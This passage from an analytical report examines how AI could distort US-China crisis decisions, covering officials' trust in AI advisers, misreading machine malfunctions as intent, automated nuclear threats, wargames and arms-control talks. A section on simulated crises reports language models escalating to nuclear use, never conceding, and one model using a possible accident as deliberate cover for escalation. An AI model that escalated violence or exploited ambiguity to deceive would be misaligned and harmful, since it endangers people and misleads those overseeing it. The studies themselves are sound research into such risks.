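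The experiments only partly support the idea that knowing more about AI reduces misplaced trust. The cadets fell for bad advice less than half as often as the public, and they switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, which is what good training should achieve. But West Point selects its students, and they were already better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right against the public's 52%. The difference between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues controlled for practice scores and AI background, and AI background did not significantly predict who made the error. The cadets' military education, rather than their knowledge of AI, may have protected them.

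Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a short course could even backfire by making wary officials overconfident. That is a guess, because they compared different people at one moment and did not train anyone. An experiment that randomly assigned officials to training would be much more informative.

The Pentagon has so far put more effort into getting AI to its staff than into training them to use it well. The strategy memo asks for hiring and talent development plans but doesn't specify what users should learn about a model's limits, and it says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In March 2026, Defense One found little evidence that the department was working to keep its users' judgement sharp or monitoring how AI affected them. Training the council would be even harder, because cabinet secretaries have little time for courses and a new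 president usually replaces nearly all of them at once.

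## Misreading an adversary that uses AI

Training can teach officials about their own AI adviser, but in a crisis they also have to work out what China is doing and why. Chivvis and Kavanagh argue that AI could make this harder, and that a crisis could then escalate even though both sides wanted to avoid conflict.

### Mistaking accidents for plans

Their argument starts from *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), a classic of political science in which Robert Jervis argued that people tend to see others' actions as more centralised, coordinated and intentional than they are. Officials know about the muddles in their own government, such as late or ignored orders, but rarely see those on the other side.

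On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed the pilot. Soviet officers there had fired without Khrushchev's permission, but to the White House it looked as if Moscow had decided to escalate. Kennedy chose not to retaliate straight away, and the two governments reached a settlement the next day.

Chivvis and Kavanagh think confidence in AI could strengthen the tendency Jervis described. If American officials believe AI systems are accurate, they will probably assume that a Chinese system does what its designers want. Suppose an uncrewed Chinese boat rams an American destroyer during the blockade. A software fault might be the cause, but if Washington never considers this, it could start a battle by sinking a Chinese ship in response. China could make the same mistake about the United States. If American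 forces had boarded the Chinese ship in the Middle East in 2026, Beijing might not have guessed that they did so because of a chatbot's error.

Numbers invented for this report illustrate how much this mistake could matter. Suppose American officials think there is a 20% chance that Beijing means to escalate. If it does, they expect to see an aggressive move 90% of the time. If it doesn't, they expect one only 10% of the time, perhaps because a captain panics. In 100 such crises, Beijing would mean to escalate in 20, and officials would see the move in 18 of those. They would also see it in 8 of the other 80. Officials who see the move should therefore put the chance that Beijing means to escalate at 18 in 26, or about 69%.

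Now suppose that China relies on a faulty AI system, and malfunctions raise the rate of unintended aggressive moves from 10% to 30%. The 80 crises without intent would then produce 24 aggressive moves, so 18 of the 42 total moves, or about 43%, would be deliberate. Officials who ignored malfunctions would still put the chance that a move was deliberate at 69%. If they retaliated whenever they thought a move was more likely deliberate than not, they would retaliate even though the actual chance was below 50%.

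A second aggressive move is normally strong further evidence of intent. But if thirty boats run the same program, they may all fail in the same way on the same night. Officials used to human opponents could easily mistake this for a coordinated attack.

Officials can also mistake a deliberate attack for a malfunction. If malfunctions are rare but Washington thinks they are common, it will be slow to recognise a real attack. Beijing could encourage this mistake by blaming software for something it did on purpose.

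### Retaliating for a machine's mistake

Chivvis and Kavanagh write that people who read an AI system's moves as intentional may be more likely to escalate, and that an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg found "just this". The study, *Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022), used two survey experiments on US national security experts. The experts thought an accident in which a rival's weapon killed American troops was more deserving of retaliation if the weapon was AI-enabled than if only human operators were involved.

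Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's result is evidence that AI could make a crisis escalate, but not that the experts misread the rival's intentions, because the event was an accident. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg conclude that the experts were less forgiving of errors by machines than of errors by people. Chivvis and Kavanagh also describe the result in terms of forgiveness, so "just this" is an odd phrase.

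What Beijing should do after an accident depends on why Americans are angry. Proof of a malfunction could calm them if they wrongly believe the attack was deliberate, but it could make them angrier if they blame China for letting an unreliable machine near American troops. That anger might be useful in the long run, since a government that expects punishment for its machines' mistakes has a good reason to test them.

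Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg also found an opposite effect, which the Carnegie article leaves out. Experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises the similar possibility that the risks of AI could make decision-makers more careful about where they use it.

### Letting a machine decide

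In the workshop's scenario, China had taken humans out of part of its decision-making and might have wanted Washington to know. The economist Thomas Schelling used the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses, to explain why giving up a choice can be an advantage. If one driver sees the other throw the steering wheel out of the window, he knows he must swerve to avoid a crash. In the blockade, China could announce that an AI system will fire on any convoy that comes within twelve miles of Taiwan, and that no official can stop it. A president who believed this would have to either hold back the convoy or accept a battle.

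The experts needed to know whether they faced a person or a machine because the right response depends on it. A private message through an ambassador might persuade a Chinese leader but would not affect a program that never received it. Sending a second aircraft carrier might make a leader hesitate, but a program might classify it as the start of an attack.

Intent is also harder to define when an attack is automated. China's leaders might have approved a rule months earlier to attack any ship that crossed a certain line, without wanting it to apply to the ship that has just done so. The system would then have worked as designed, even though the leaders hadn't quite decided to attack that ship.

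In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether a nuclear version of the tactic would work on the British public and members of parliament. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. Some participants read that Putin had threatened to respond with at least one nuclear weapon. Others were also told that an AI system would launch the weapon automatically if Russia's sensors detected a NATO attack.

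In the first survey, of 800 members of the public, automation raised the perceived chance that Russia would carry out its threat by about 12 percentage points. It also raised the share who strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line from 10.9% to 20%. That survey specified that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. A second survey, of about 1,060 people, left this out. People still found the automated threat more credible, but the effect on their willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

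The 117 members of parliament put the chance of a nuclear attack at about 39% whether or not a machine was in charge, but they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the red line when a machine was in charge. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimate for an unfamiliar system that nobody could bargain with, and may also have thought an automated threat would give them a better excuse for backing down.

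Automation might help a government get its way, but the surveys skipped the hardest step, which is proving that the threat is real. Participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and that the system was on. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), the same researchers acknowledge that a real government would struggle to prove this. It would not want to share the source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it, and it would be tempted to bluff. They argue that a threat could still work if the other side thought there was a reasonable chance it was true. In that case, the confusion the experts felt in the workshop could help China coerce the United States, though it would also make an accidental war more likely.

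The first survey also casts some doubt on the claim that people trust AI too much to suspect a malfunction. The public thought Russia was about 13 percentage points more likely to launch a nuclear weapon by mistake if the system was automated, though the politicians saw no significant difference. But both groups estimated the risk in advance, and people who have just been attacked may be less willing to consider a software fault.

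*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), comes closer to the workshop's puzzle. In early 2023, the think tank ran two games in which 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, had to defend a small ally against a nuclear-armed rival. The researchers randomly gave some players an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities and left the others uncertain about them.

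At first, knowing about the rival's AI made no significant difference to how forcefully the players responded. In the third round, after the rival had struck airfields, ports, satellites and early-warning radars, the players who knew about its AI chose limited strikes that left it a way out. Those who didn't know chose heavier conventional attacks, hoping to end the fighting sooner.

This fits Chivvis and Kavanagh's view that uncertainty about AI makes escalation more likely, but it is weak evidence. The researchers made about six main comparisons, and only this one was significant. Six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one such result by luck about a quarter of the time. The players also discussed the crisis in groups, so the games did not yield 29 independent judgements. The two groups did not differ significantly in how likely they thought nuclear escalation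 was.

### Models that choose to escalate

An adversary's AI could also recommend an attack without malfunctioning, and the other side would be right to read the attack as intentional. This danger is separate from human misperception, and researchers study it through experiments on how language models behave in simulated crises.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Over 21 games, Claude escalated to using tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. The models could also make concessions, from a minor one to complete surrender, but none ever did, and at most they reduced the violence.

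GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on time pressure. It crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. In two games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of not following through on threats just before GPT-5.2 launched a devastating attack. A council that judged a Chinese system by its behaviour in quiet months could similarly underestimate what it would do in a crisis.

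Payne also built accidents into the game: the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model. Two of these accidents turned severe escalations by GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war. Claude sometimes reasoned that its opponent would take an accident for part of a plan, and used this as cover for a deliberate escalation. If an opponent might reason this way, its apology for a malfunction would be hard to believe.

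These results don't show that a real system would start a nuclear war. Payne's instructions gave one side a leader with a high tolerance for risk, and in some scenarios a loss at the deadline was final. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* attributes the study's media attention to decades of films about AI and nuclear weapons, which may explain the headlines but doesn't rebut the results. A better reason for caution is that models behave very differently from one game to another. In the game Jaffer and Jones described, GPT-4 was less willing than the humans to confront China.

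The wording of a model's instructions can make a large difference to how much it escalates. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) had a small open model, Mistral-7B, play eight countries over fourteen simulated days. They scored each action from -2, for steps such as starting peace talks, to 60, for a nuclear attack. The average score was 6.37 with the standard instructions. Adding fewer than 50 words that told the model to think privately about ways to de-escalate cut the average by 57%, to 2.76, and the model launched no nuclear attacks. Reducing the randomness of the model's output, without changing the instructions, lowered the average by 48%.

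Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their fix is easy to apply and clearly worth using, but they tested only one model and ran each version ten times. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a country that gave up everything it wanted could score very well. Tensions still rose over the fourteen days, though by less. Washington can write the instructions for its own system but is unlikely to see Beijing's. If 50 words can change a model's behaviour this much, the council could predict little from knowing only which model China uses.

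Kavanagh later told TIME that the human toll of war restrains states. A program takes that toll into account only if its training or instructions lead it to, and Payne's models had no soldiers or cities to lose. Leaders who put such a system in charge would still have soldiers and cities to lose, which is a strong reason for them to keep the final decision.

### Norms and talks with China

The second recommendation in the Carnegie article is meant to reduce this uncertainty. Chivvis and Kavanagh want something like an arms control regime for AI, with norms and acceptable uses that cover the United States and its adversaries. Washington and its main allies already agree on some of this, but Chivvis and Kavanagh argue that a regime would need to include China to have a real impact. In the blockade, it would help a great deal if both governments had promised that a person would approve any decision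 to fire on a ship, and each had reason to believe the other.

Chivvis and Kavanagh acknowledge the obstacles. The parties would have to agree on principles and find a way to check compliance, and a satellite photograph of a missile silo doesn't show whether an officer or a program gives the order to fire. Commercial firms, rather than governments, lead AI development, and the technology changes so quickly that a rule written for one generation of systems may not fit the next. Hands-tying is another obstacle, because a government that hopes to gain from an automated threat has little reason to give it up.

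The American and Chinese governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a month before the paper appeared. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on their technology, and the meeting produced no joint statement. Chivvis and Kavanagh expected progress to remain slow.

Agreement on one narrow point came sooner than that, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement had no means of verification. It also did not cover conventional weapons, so a Chinese AI system that fired on a convoy off Taiwan would not have violated it.

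In May 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. That August, Schwartz and Horowitz still described the nuclear commitment as informal. They propose a legally binding ban on automated nuclear launch, which more nuclear powers would join and each participant would write into its own law. They concede that compliance might be impossible to verify, but think cheating would have worse consequences if the promise were formal.

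American experts disagree about how much to attempt. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has argued for talks on military AI, while authors at the Brookings Institution prefer modest technical exchanges to an arms control deal. Such exchanges are easier to arrange, and engineers could use them to compare ways of testing a model for dangerous failures without revealing what either military does with it. Better testing on both sides would mean fewer malfunctions to misread, but Washington still would not know whether a person in Beijing had approved an attack.

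Military talks could address that question. CSIS recommends that, before a crisis in the Taiwan Strait, American and Chinese officials discuss how automation affects escalation. They could agree, for example, on how to notify each other of a malfunction. The United States would need this as much as China, since in the wargame Lamparth and colleagues ran, an American AI weapon misfired and killed Chinese militiamen.

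A notification helps only if someone receives and believes it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined.
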